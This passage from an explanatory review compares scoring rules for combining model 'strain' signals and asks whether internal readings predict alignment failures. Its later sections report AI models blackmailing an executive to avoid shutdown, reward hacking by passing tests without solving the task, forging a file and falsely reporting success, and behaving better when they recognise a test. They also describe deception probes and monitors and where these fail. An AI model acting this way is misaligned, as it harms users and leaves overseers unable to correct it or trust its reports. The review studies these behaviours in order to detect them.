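| Correlation with failed tests | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The five rules produce four different winners.

The count gives a run one point for each signal on which it is among the two worst. This assumes that how far a value lies past the threshold doesn't matter. Run B scores highest, with points for attention and drift. If its drift were 0.54 instead of 0.60, run E would get that point and score highest instead.

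A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. Averaging z-scores assumes that one standard deviation of any signal indicates as much strain as one standard deviation of any other. Run A ranks first because its attention penalty is almost two standard deviations above average, although that is a difference of only 0.03.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised signals that varies most between runs, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. It gives more weight to signals that correlate with one another, so using it assumes that what they share is what the designer wants to measure. In these runs, drift and entropy correlate at 0.56 and attention correlates with neither, so drift and entropy get equal weight, attention gets none, and run C ranks first.

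Fitted weights come from a regression that predicts the number of failed tests. On standardised signals, the weights are 0.92 for drift, 0.11 for entropy and −0.16 for attention, and run D scores highest. Entropy gets little weight, even though it correlates 0.62 with failures, because drift provides most of the same information. This method works only if failed tests are the right outcome and there are enough runs to estimate the weights. Six runs are far too few for three weights and a constant, so the fitted index's correlation of 0.99 with failures is weak evidence that it would predict failures in the next migration.

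The last column uses the weights that Marwah and colleagues chose on theoretical grounds: 0.40 for attention, 0.35 for entropy and 0.25 for drift. Applying them directly to the penalties assumes that a penalty of 0.5 is equally bad on every signal. Run C again has the highest score, mainly because of its high entropy penalty.

### The case for equal weights

Psychologists have long had to choose weights when predicting outcomes such as students' grades from several test scores. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that unequal weights are rarely worth using when the only goal is prediction. He advised reversing signals where necessary so that higher values predict more of the outcome, discarding the doubtful ones, standardising the rest and adding them up.

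Suppose a single signal and the outcome are both standardised, and the signal's best weight is $\beta$. Using another weight $a$ leaves a further share $(\beta - a)^2$ of the outcome's variance unexplained. Because the error is squared, a small error in the weight loses very little. If the best weight is 0.9, any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 loses at most 1 per cent of the variance. For uncorrelated signals, the losses add up. If the best weights for three such signals are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, together the signals explain 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09, or 50 per cent of the variance. Giving each a weight of 0.4 loses 0.01 + 0 + 0.01, so the equal weights still explain 48 per cent.

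Equal weights can even do better than fitted ones on new data. A regression partly fits the noise in its sample, and a few extreme cases can distort its weights. Equal weights avoid both problems because they don't depend on the sample.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collected evidence from studies of real predictions. The table shows how well human judges' predictions and three kinds of weighted sum correlated with the outcome in three of these studies. The random weights had the right sign but were otherwise arbitrary. The figures for fitted weights come from cases the regression had not used.

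| Prediction | Cases per predictor | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from 11 questionnaire scores | 78 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades, from 10 measures | 9 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by university staff, from 3 measures | 37 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time and better than fitted weights twice. Fitted weights did clearly better in the psychiatric study, which had by far the most cases per predictor. Dawes suggests that a regression needs about 15 to 20 cases per predictor before its weights predict new data better than equal weights do. Three signals would then need 45 to 60 migrations with known outcomes, and a weighted sum of 30 features, the number in Gupta and colleagues' load score, would need 450 to 600.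 Someone who can run a language model thousands of times can easily meet this requirement, so the case for equal weights is weaker for language models than it was for graduate admissions. The main obstacle is likely to be finding a trustworthy measure of the outcome.

Wainer's two conditions for equal weights are that the signals must point the right way and should correlate positively with one another. The second condition matters because the choice of weights affects the score more when the correlation is lower. For example, if standardised signals $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, the scores $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate at 0.80, as Dawes notes. If $X$ and $Y$ correlate at 0.5, the scores correlate at 0.93, and the choice between them hardly matters. If $X$ and $Y$ correlate at −0.5, the scores correlate at only 0.50, because the signals partly cancel and what remains depends on the weights.

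The first condition fails in the invented data. Run A has the highest attention penalty but the second-fewest failed tests, and across the six runs a higher attention penalty goes with slightly fewer failures. The average of all three z-scores correlates 0.71 with failures. Dropping attention raises this to 0.91, a much larger gain than any plausible reweighting of drift and entropy could bring. Attention also had the wrong sign in Marwah and colleagues' test against repetition, so Wainer's argument would not apply to their index for that outcome. The direction of entropy is doubtful too, because low entropy can accompany either a loop or a correct answer, and Wainer says that nobody should use a signal whose direction is unknown.

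Dawes also recommends equal weights when there is no outcome to fit. His example is an admissions committee that wants to select for long-term professional success, which nobody can measure for at least 20 years. Designers of strain indices are in a similar position, since nobody can observe strain. But the committee has good reason to believe that intelligence and past achievement help a career. Designers have weaker reasons to believe that their signals track strain, and without an outcome or a well-supported theory they cannot check whether each signal rises or falls with it.

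### Comparisons of scoring rules for allostatic load

Medical researchers have tried many of these rules on the same people. *A comparative analysis of measurement approaches for physiological dysregulation* (2005) used data on older people in Taiwan and found that the choice of biomarkers and the way of combining them both had modest effects on predictions. Counts that gave points for unusually low values as well as unusually high ones seemed to predict a wider range of health outcomes, as did scores that used the full measurements instead of recording only whether they crossed a threshold.

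McLoughlin, Kenny and McCrory (2020), in *Does the choice of Allostatic Load scoring algorithm matter*, compared 14 scoring rules in 4,477 Irish people aged 50 and over. The rules included counts with various thresholds, z-scores, and scores that gave each bodily system its own weight. The choice of rule again made a modest difference. A rule that accounted for medication predicted walking speed and self-rated health marginally better than the others, and allostatic load generally failed to predict grip strength. *Comprehensive allostatic load risk index*, however, says the same study found that accounting for medication and using sex-specific thresholds strongly improved the fit. Both descriptions may be correct, because a small improvement in prediction can be statistically significant in a sample this large.

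Fitted weights did better in the third comparison. *Exploring the Optimal Allostatic Load Scoring Method in Women of Reproductive Age* (Li, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2019) tested five methods: a count, z-scores, factor analysis, a method that assigns people partly to several groups, and weights fitted to each outcome by logistic regression. The fitted weights predicted high blood pressure significantly better than every other method, and diabetes significantly better than the count. For poor general health, all five methods did about equally well. Li and colleagues recommend fitted weights when outcome data are available and suggest the simple count otherwise.

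This pattern makes sense because allostatic load indices usually include blood pressure and blood sugar, so a regression that predicts high blood pressure or diabetes can put most of its weight on the one biomarker that nearly defines the outcome. The resulting index may be a good test for diabetes, but it hardly measures wear on the whole body. No biomarker comes as close to defining general health, and the choice of rule made little difference in predicting it. A strain index fitted to repetition would similarly tend to become a detector of low entropy.

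McCrory and colleagues cite all three comparisons in defence of the count. The count is also practical because researchers don't have to convert measurements from different laboratories to a common standard or transform skewed data. However, the comparisons do not show that any rule for combining signals would work for a strain index. Many of them involved a dozen or so biomarkers, most of which were associated with the outcome in the expected direction, and Wainer cites a 1938 result that almost any weights give the same prediction when there are enough correlated signals. The choice of weights can matter much more in an index of three signals.

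Counting every signal equally still gives more weight to systems with more signals. Chamberlain and colleagues measured three stress-related hormones and eleven metabolic markers in their Swiss cohort, so in a plain count metabolism could contribute eleven points and the hormones only three. In one of their scores, they therefore divided each system's points by its number of biomarkers before adding the systems together. A strain index with several versions of entropy would need a similar correction.

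Researchers can also report results under several scoring rules instead of justifying a single one. *Stable Longitudinal Screening of Latent Physiological Dysregulation from Psychometric Data* (Alecu, 2026) defined high risk in three ways, by quartiles, z-scores and clinical thresholds. It used the same biomarkers each time, so any difference between the results came from the scoring rule. Doing the same for a strain index would take almost no extra work once the signals were recorded.

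### Stated weights and actual influence

A weight of 0.40 looks like 40 per cent of the score, but a signal also needs to vary if it is to influence which runs score higher. For uncorrelated signals, the variance of a weighted sum is

$$\text{Var}(S) = \sum_i w_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of signal $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. The table applies this to the weights of the Fatigue Index, with invented standard deviations not far from those of the six runs.

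| Signal | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Share of the score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.0080 | 0.5% |
| Entropy | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.1050 | 88% |
| Drift | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 11% |

Attention has the largest weight but almost no influence on the score, because it varies only a fifteenth as much as entropy. It would need 15 times entropy's weight to contribute equally. With the current weights, the score would rank runs almost entirely by entropy.

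Standardising the signals first would bring their shares of influence closer to the stated weights, at 46 per cent for attention, 36 for entropy and 18 for drift. It would also enlarge small differences that may be noise, which is why run A had the highest average z-score.

A signal's influence on the index depends on the runs and the model as well as the formula. If prompts differ greatly in length, attention to them will vary more and account for more of the index's variance. In the appendix to the Fatigue Index paper, the standard deviation of entropy ranges from 0.81 for Llama-2-13B-Chat to 2.47 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, and that of the drift statistic ranges from 0.038 to 0.796. The same three weights can therefore produce an index dominated by entropy in one model and by drift in another.

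*Chatsparent* gives drift the smallest weight because its scale differs between models. This treats a problem of scale as one of importance. The differences between models remain, because a smaller weight reduces drift's influence by the same proportion in every model, including those in which drift already varies little. Marwah and colleagues later justified the same weight on the grounds that drift is a noisier signal. That is a better reason for a low weight, but the weight alone still doesn't determine how much influence drift has.

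### Why the order depends on the scale

A designer also has to choose the scale on which to add the signals. Suppose one run has penalties of 0.1 and 0.8 on two signals, and another run has 0.4 and 0.4. With equal weights, the first run has the higher sum, 0.9 to 0.8. If the designer takes the square root of each penalty before adding, the second run has the higher sum, 1.26 to 1.21. Taking square roots preserves the order of values within each signal, so the two runs still rank the same on each signal alone.

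Researchers often choose between such scales. Many report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the entropy, instead of entropy itself. The healthy band of the Fatigue Index begins at an entropy of 3.8, or a perplexity of about 45. Halfway to zero, at an entropy of 1.9, the penalty is 0.5. The same state has a perplexity of about 6.7, and applying the same formula to perplexity gives a penalty of (45 − 6.7)/45, or 0.85. In the earlier worked example, with attention and drift penalties of 0.8 and 0.4, this would raise the index from 0.595 to about 0.72 without any change in the model.

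The example conflicts with one of the five axioms that Marwah and colleagues set for a fatigue score. As written, their axiom of scale invariance requires the ranking to stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the signals. A weighted sum cannot do this if two or more signals have nonzero weight, and hardly any other rule can. Suppose that one run is worse on drift and another is worse on entropy. By stretching or squeezing each scale separately, we can turn their values into those of any other pair of runs that conflicts in the same way. A rule that satisfies the axiom must therefore rank every such pair by the same signal, so with two signals it ranks runs by one of them and uses the other at most to break ties.

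Marwah and colleagues also give a weaker reading of the property, in which it holds "in the ordinal sense" and does not make absolute values comparable between settings. They add that their fixed penalty formulas select one calibrated scale. But the order itself changes in the example, so the weaker reading does not remove the conflict if it still implies a stable order. The point about the fixed scale is defensible. Using the same formulas everywhere settles the ranking, but it does so because the designers chose a scale, and someone has to justify that choice.

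The conflict also affects a theorem in their appendix, which states that an additive score satisfying some of the axioms must be a weighted sum of transformed signals. One of these axioms is scale invariance, which an additive score satisfies only if a single signal decides the ranking. Another is compositionality, which already requires the score to be a weighted sum. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to add the three signals.

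Economists have studied the same problem in environmental indices, which may combine pollutants measured in different units. Ebert and Welsch (2004) called such an index meaningful if its ranking does not depend on arbitrary choices of measurement scale. If only the units are arbitrary, as with grams or kilograms, a geometric mean meets this standard, because a change of unit multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. With a sum of the raw values, a change of unit can alter the ranking. If any increasing transformation is allowed, the geometric mean's ranking can change as well. Designers of a strain index therefore need a reason to think that equal steps in a penalty indicate equal steps in strain. Experiments that raise demand by known amounts, as Kutomanov did with the number of rules, could help to provide one.

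### When a good signal hides a bad one

Any sum with positive weights is compensatory: a good value on one signal can make up for a bad value on another. This is often reasonable in admissions, where better grades can offset a weaker test score, but less reasonable in a warning system. Suppose a model puts no attention on the first 64 tokens of its prompt, but its entropy is in the healthy band and its activations have not drifted. The attention penalty is 1 and the others are 0, so the Fatigue Index is 0.40, below the alarm threshold of 0.50. Every weight in the index is below 0.50, so even the worst value on one signal cannot trigger the alarm by itself.

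One alternative is to use the maximum penalty as the score. The model that ignores its prompt would then score 1. But the signals must be on comparable scales, or one signal may always determine the score. In all six invented runs, attention has the highest penalty, so the maximum would equal the attention penalty. The maximum is also sensitive to noise, because one faulty signal can produce a high score.

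A geometric mean is a compromise. It has to use the healthy remainder of each signal, which is 1 minus the penalty, because a geometric mean of the penalties themselves would fall to zero whenever any one signal was perfect. With the weights of the Fatigue Index, the score would be

$$G = 1 - (1-\phi_A)^{0.40}\,(1-\phi_D)^{0.25}\,(1-\phi_E)^{0.35}$$

If the attention penalty is 0.9 and the others are each 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.42, below the alarm threshold. The geometric version gives 0.63. In that version, good values still lower the score, but by less when another signal is close to its worst.

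The engineer could also compare the signals as a profile instead of combining them into a total. A profile ranks one run above another only if the first is worse on at least one signal and no better on any. In the invented data, every other run is worse than run F in this sense, so F comes last under every rule. The profile doesn't rank runs A to E against each other, so any ranking of them depends on a judgement about how to trade one signal against another.

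A profile can narrow a dispute, as in a case described by Dawes. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted to change to a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, but opponents feared worse injuries. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on both concerns. All but eight were clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of the eight. The policymakers could not agree on weights and accepted equal ones, which led to a bullet with more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the one in use.

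A profile also helps the engineer decide what to do. If attention to the instructions has collapsed, repeating them might help, while very low entropy is a reason to check for a loop. Even the Fatigue Index's designers use the separate signals. *Chatsparent* puts the original prompt back in front of the recent text when attention falls below a threshold set for that signal, and Marwah and colleagues recommend inspecting the signals individually rather than relying on the aggregate. The drawback is that each threshold adds another opportunity for a false alarm, which the designer has to consider when setting it.

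### The same dispute over human workload

Researchers have argued for decades about the weights and totals of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reviews its history. Hart and Staveland developed the index at NASA in the 1980s. Its six scales, each from 0 to 100, cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Between 2006 and 2024, 522 papers at the main conference on human–computer interaction used it.

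The original NASA-TLX weighted its six workload ratings. Most researchers now use the raw ratings, because weighting takes time and has no clear benefit. We would expect this lack of benefit from Wainer's argument, since the six ratings often correlate. Hart takes the correlations as a sign that the scales all measure "some aspect of the same underlying entity". On that view, workload is one thing, so a simple total of the ratings loses little information.

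But researchers also use the separate scales to diagnose problems with a design, which makes sense only if the scales measure partly different things. Suppose one pilot rates mental demand at 90, effort at 80, physical demand at 10 and the other three scales at 20, while another rates all six at 40. Both average 40, but the first pilot probably needs a simpler display, which can't be inferred from the total. The same scales can serve both uses to some extent. If mental demand and frustration correlate at 0.6, they share 36 per cent of their variance, which is enough to make a total fairly insensitive to its weights and still leaves most of each scale's variation for diagnosis.

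Correlations cannot show that workload is a single entity, for the same reasons they cannot show this for strain. But the questionnaire has an advantage over a strain index because people rate the task in plain terms on all six scales, and a higher rating for frustration or effort clearly means a greater burden. A designer who drops the weights from a strain index still has to show that higher readings for attention, drift and entropy mean more strain.

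## Can internal scores predict deception, cheating and other alignment failures?

A strain index is most valuable if it warns of failures that the engineer would otherwise miss. Suppose the database migration goes wrong. The model might repeat one command until somebody stops it, which is degraded text. It might write a faulty query that loses some customer records, which is a wrong answer. Or it might find that the new database fails its tests, change the tests so that they pass, and report success. This is an alignment failure, meaning behaviour against what the developer or user intends. A score that predicts one of these failures may not predict the others. Marwah and colleagues tested the Fatigue Index only against repetition.

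An alignment failure can be scored as a success. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that had to forward a return label by email and found that the attachment was unreadable. One told the user. The other created its own text file with the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run got the higher score for completing the task, so an index that predicted task scores perfectly would have rated the forgery as the better run.

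### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some of the best evidence that internal states affect alignment failures comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote short stories about a character experiencing that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.

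They then recorded the activations for each story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is the average over its 1,200 stories minus the average across all the emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

A monitor can measure how far the model's activations at any token point along this direction.

The readings sometimes responded to things other than emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions of greatest variation that together accounted for half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector. The main findings were similar without this step, and the researchers acknowledge that some confounds probably remain.

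They also varied the emotional meaning of a prompt while keeping its wording almost constant. In one template, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the number of milligrams changes. The fear reading rose as the dose became dangerous. This is good evidence of discriminant validity, because neither length nor emotional vocabulary can explain the rise.

The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, not a lasting state of the assistant. In one test, users expressed emotions that the assistant would not be expected to share. Readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The readings just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the average over the reply's first 20 tokens, so they offer some prediction, but only about a sentence ahead.

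Earlier text still had some effect. When a user described a marriage as going well or badly and then wrote an identical sentence about a party, activations in the later layers differed during that sentence. Attention also gives the model access to earlier emotional content, so it can track an emotion without holding it in a persistent state. A strain index read in the fourth hour may therefore contain no trace of desperation in the second. A monitor would have to read the vectors continuously and keep its own record.

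### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and steering with that vector raised scores by 212 points on average. Steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors that were more strongly associated with high scores without steering also tended to raise scores more when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85).

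In one test of misbehaviour, the model acted as an email assistant and read company messages showing that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, an early, unreleased version of the model chose blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. The "desperate" reading spiked while the model reasoned about what to do and fell to its usual level when it returned to ordinary emails. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely behaves this way.

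The other test concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The model had to write code that met impossible requirements, such as summing a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit. The "desperate" reading rose as the model's attempts failed. The model then wrote a shortcut that used a mathematical property shared by all the test cases to pass them without solving the general problem. Again, steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of cheating and steering towards "calm" lowered it.

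*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's open model Gemma4-31B, shows how weak such effects can be. It steered the model at a single layer, with 100 runs per condition.

| Condition | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Add "calm" | 82% |
| No steering | 86% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% |
| Subtract "calm" | 91% |

*Gemotions* says the nine-point spread demonstrates causal influence. The rates fall in the expected order, but a simple test of the difference between the two extremes gives a p-value of about 0.06, and adding "desperate" led to only three more cases of blackmail than no steering. The unsteered rate was already 86 per cent, which left little room for an increase. The replication is consistent with Anthropic's results but adds little support for them.

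### Specific directions, not a total

These experiments support monitoring particular directions more than adding signals together, partly because "calm" affects different failures differently. It reduced blackmail and reward hacking, but activating the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led to sycophancy, according to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions*. A composite would have to treat calm as lowering the risk of blackmail and raising the risk of sycophancy. No single set of weights can do both, so this result counts against a formative index as well as a reflective one.

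The strength of a signal can also affect how a model fails. The Decoder reports that moderate steering towards "angry" raised the rate of blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Both are failures, but a monitor trained to predict blackmail would have fewer cases to detect at the highest readings.

The vectors also do not reduce to one dimension of distress. The main axis, running roughly from negative to positive emotions, accounted for 26 per cent of the variance among them, and the next, roughly the intensity of the emotion, accounted for 15 per cent. A score based only on how negative the readings were would discard most of what distinguishes the emotions.

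These results also don't cover the usual components of a strain index, such as entropy, drift and attention to the prompt. Steering with "desperate" changes behaviour, but this is not evidence that changing any of those components would, or that any of them rises when "desperate" does. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that language models also represent fatigue, and their method could probably extract a vector for it. But that vector would represent the concept of fatigue as it appears in stories, and an assistant rarely expresses fatigue outside role play.

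### From causing a failure to predicting one

Anthropic suggests using spikes in "desperate" or similar readings as an early warning. Steering experiments alone cannot show how well this would work. Suppose the "desperate" reading rises by the same amount in 100 unsteered runs because the model reads in each that it will be shut down. The model blackmails the executive in 22 of them, and something else, such as random token sampling, determines which runs end in blackmail. The reading then has an AUROC of 0.5 for blackmail, even if steering it up or down would change the rate.

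Conversely, a reading might predict blackmail well because it reflects the shutdown message, even though steering it has no effect. To show that a reading predicts failure, researchers need readings from unsteered runs in similar situations, including runs that end in failure and runs that don't.

Steering may also push activations further than they ever move in ordinary use, so a large effect from steering would be weak evidence about the effects of small differences between ordinary runs.

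Researchers disagree about what the vectors represent. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model trained on human writing may inherit the relationships between emotion concepts without having emotions of its own. Steering would still work, because the model uses those concepts to predict text. Evidence that a state belongs to the model would be structure that follows the model's own operating history and that human emotion concepts cannot fully explain. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions whether the representations do for Claude what emotions do for living things. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves say that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience.

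The dispute matters less for a warning system than for a measure of strain. A representation of a desperate character could predict cheating if the model writes what such a character would do, but calling the reading the model's own strain requires further evidence.

### Probes for risky situations

Probe studies measure prediction in ordinary text, but they don't always predict failure. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. They used training examples written by GPT-4o and activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, then tested the probes on six other datasets, which included medical notes and conversations about mental health.

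The best type of probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. But it caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of low-stakes ones. The best monitor that used a language model to read the text caught 55 per cent. The probe's main advantage was that it needed about a millionth of the computation, because it reused activations that Llama had already computed.

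The test was easier than ordinary use would be because McKenzie and colleagues had removed ambiguous cases, and half of the remaining ones were high-stakes. GPT-4o labeled the cases by reading the text, so the test could not show whether activations contain a warning that the text does not. Detecting high stakes is also different from detecting failure, since a model may give excellent medical advice or lie about something trivial.

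Probes and text monitors made different mistakes, which is the more useful result for designers of composites. McKenzie and colleagues ran the probe on every conversation, sent those with the least certain scores to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those cases. For the same amount of computation, this did better than either method alone, and it helped even when the language model was worse than the probe. This composite has demonstrated incremental validity, but both of its detectors were trained or instructed to find the same outcome, while the signals in a strain index usually lack a common target.

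### Probes for wrong answers

Other studies try to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions that differ from those used to develop the predictor. In one of its five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. When the dollar sign is replaced with a lira sign, the model makes more mistakes, even though the arithmetic is the same.

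Their best method first finds where the model stores an intermediate result that it needs for the task. They then copy that part of the activations from a new question into the model while it works on old questions that it can answer. If the model now gives the same answer it gave to the new question, the intermediate result probably plays its usual role in producing the answer, and the answer is likely to be right. If the output changes erratically, the model probably reached its answer to the new question some other way.

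This method improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier ones, which used the model's confidence or probes trained on activations without regard to their role. The result suggests that signals work better when researchers have tied them to a known mechanism. Entropy and drift are not tied to the mechanism behind any particular task. However, researchers have to work out the mechanism first, which is feasible for comparing prices but not yet for migrating a database.

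A designer can't assume that change inside a model indicates trouble. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far the activations moved from each token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that changed them most. In models trained to reason at length, more movement was associated with correct answers, especially in mathematics and science. The Fatigue Index treats movement away from the prompt as a bad sign, although this is a different measure, since activations can move a lot between tokens without ending up far from where they started.

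Furuya and Tanimura compared their score with entropy, perplexity and token count as predictors of correctness. The score was competitive with these measures. Token count also did well, because these models tend to write less on problems they solve. In one model, the score still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, so it measured more than length.

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to predict which reasoning runs would never finish. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 200 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. In the first run, the model finished 113 problems and got 96.5 per cent of them right. It reached the limit on the other 87 and got 11.5 per cent of those right. An early warning would therefore save a lot of computation.

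Oladri and colleagues ran the problems again and trained probes on the activations at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens. They compared the probes with a baseline of seven features that need no activations, including the average and trend of the entropy and the rate of repeated phrases. At these points, probes on layer 16 had AUROCs between 0.561 and 0.615 and beat the baseline by 0.035 on average (p = 0.063). Of all 28 layers, layer 20 did best after 150 tokens, with an AUROC of 0.608 and a standard deviation of 0.080 across five splits of the data. Adding the baseline features to the activations made little difference.

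Even these figures may be too high. The 0.608 comes from the best of 28 layers, and Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so 0.45 would become 0.55. With this adjustment, a probe with no predictive power would score above 0.5 on average. Training on labelled examples already sets the direction of a probe's scores, so a result below 0.5 should count as a failure.

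The problem's position in the competition was a better predictor. AIME problems get harder from the first to the fifteenth. In the first run, the last five positions contained 41 of the 87 unfinished problems, but only 18 of the 113 finished ones. Predicting failure for those positions and success for the rest gives an AUROC of 0.66. The probe may therefore have partly detected the problem's difficulty, so the results only weakly support the conclusion that the model's internal state reveals early on whether it will finish.

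### Probes for deception

Deception probes come closer to the outcome that matters for alignment. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to recognise falsehoods in nine models, using up to 152,980 examples, and compared them with language models that read the text. After one large Qwen model had begun misbehaving, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of its steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. The gap was smaller on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether agents secretly sabotage their tasks, but the probes still did better for two of the three largest models. These results are good evidence that activations can provide information beyond the text, although the probes were trained to detect falsehood, not strain.

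*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how such probes can fail. It cites probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or to deceive, which reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. But it also cites a study of models trained further with automatically checked rewards, in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar subjects was 0.376. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

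In its own experiments, probes trained only on cooperative contexts had an AUROC close to zero at the final layer when the model deceived, while probes trained on a mixture of contexts scored 1.000. An AUROC near zero means the ranking was almost perfectly reversed, so the information was still there but its direction had changed. A monitor with a fixed threshold would have flagged true statements and missed the lies. The model's confidence in its answers did not explain where the probes worked, which is a bad sign for an index that relies on entropy.

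Zhang and colleagues tested probes on longer tasks. Their benchmark contains 477 tasks with some source of pressure, such as a threat to the agent's future use, a broken tool or a limit on queries. Each task has a matching version without the pressure. A language model judges the agent's report against what the agent had seen and done by then. An agent that admits its failure does not count as deceptive.

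Zhang and colleagues' best reported AUROC was 0.979. But with false alarms in 2 per cent of honest runs, the probe detected 56.8 per cent of deceptive ones, and with false alarms in 1 per cent it detected only 18.9 per cent. They replayed the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations rather than the agents' own. The probe therefore worked like a monitor that reads text, and its success is not evidence about whether the deceiving agents were in a state of strain.

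### Failures under pressure and failures without strain

Some alignment failures plausibly come with strain. Claude's "desperate" reading rose with repeated failure before Claude cheated, and Jhaveri and colleagues found more misbehaviour in Gemma after seven rejections than after seven neutral replies. *FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that stressful stories in the system prompt made some models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Many agents also seem to deceive only when they can't complete a task honestly. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro clean up an inbox, it used up its quota of queries without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

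But the pressure alone, without strain, may explain these failures. An agent that succeeds in deleting the threads has no reason to lie about it, so lies will be more common after failed attempts even if failing has no effect on the agent's internal state. A strain index would add information only if it could predict which of the agents that ran out of queries would lie.

Other failures seem to involve no strain. Sycophancy, for example, can accompany calm and affection. In some of Anthropic's steered runs, the model cheated while its written reasoning looked methodical and composed. The "desperate" vector was high in those runs because the researchers had raised it, but the runs still show that a monitor can't rely on the tone of the text.

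Planned deception is a harder case because the definition of strain does not require lying to be difficult for the model. A model with a planned false account may write it as fluently as a true one, with low entropy and close attention to its instructions. The Fatigue Index would penalise the low entropy, but it does the same to honest, confident reports.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe wrong answers unrelated to wear. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. They traced the fall to a feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Steering against that one feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. An index that treated lost attention as fatigue would have mislabelled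 a form of refusal, and repeating the request in a new conversation would not have helped.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This direction matters for predicting behaviour outside tests, but it is not a kind of strain. If designers validate an index on tests that the model recognises, they may find few failures to predict and learn little about failures elsewhere.

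Even a valid strain index would therefore miss some alignment failures, and the ones it missed might include the most deliberate.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of alignment failures and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of sound runs. If one run in a thousand contains a failure, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.001}{0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

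The engineer would therefore have to review about 56 alarms to find one failure. The next table compares this monitor with Zhang and colleagues' probe and with a monitor with far fewer false alarms. It covers 100,000 runs, 100 of which contain a failure.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
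| Zhang and colleagues' probe at 2% false alarms | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe at 1% false alarms | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
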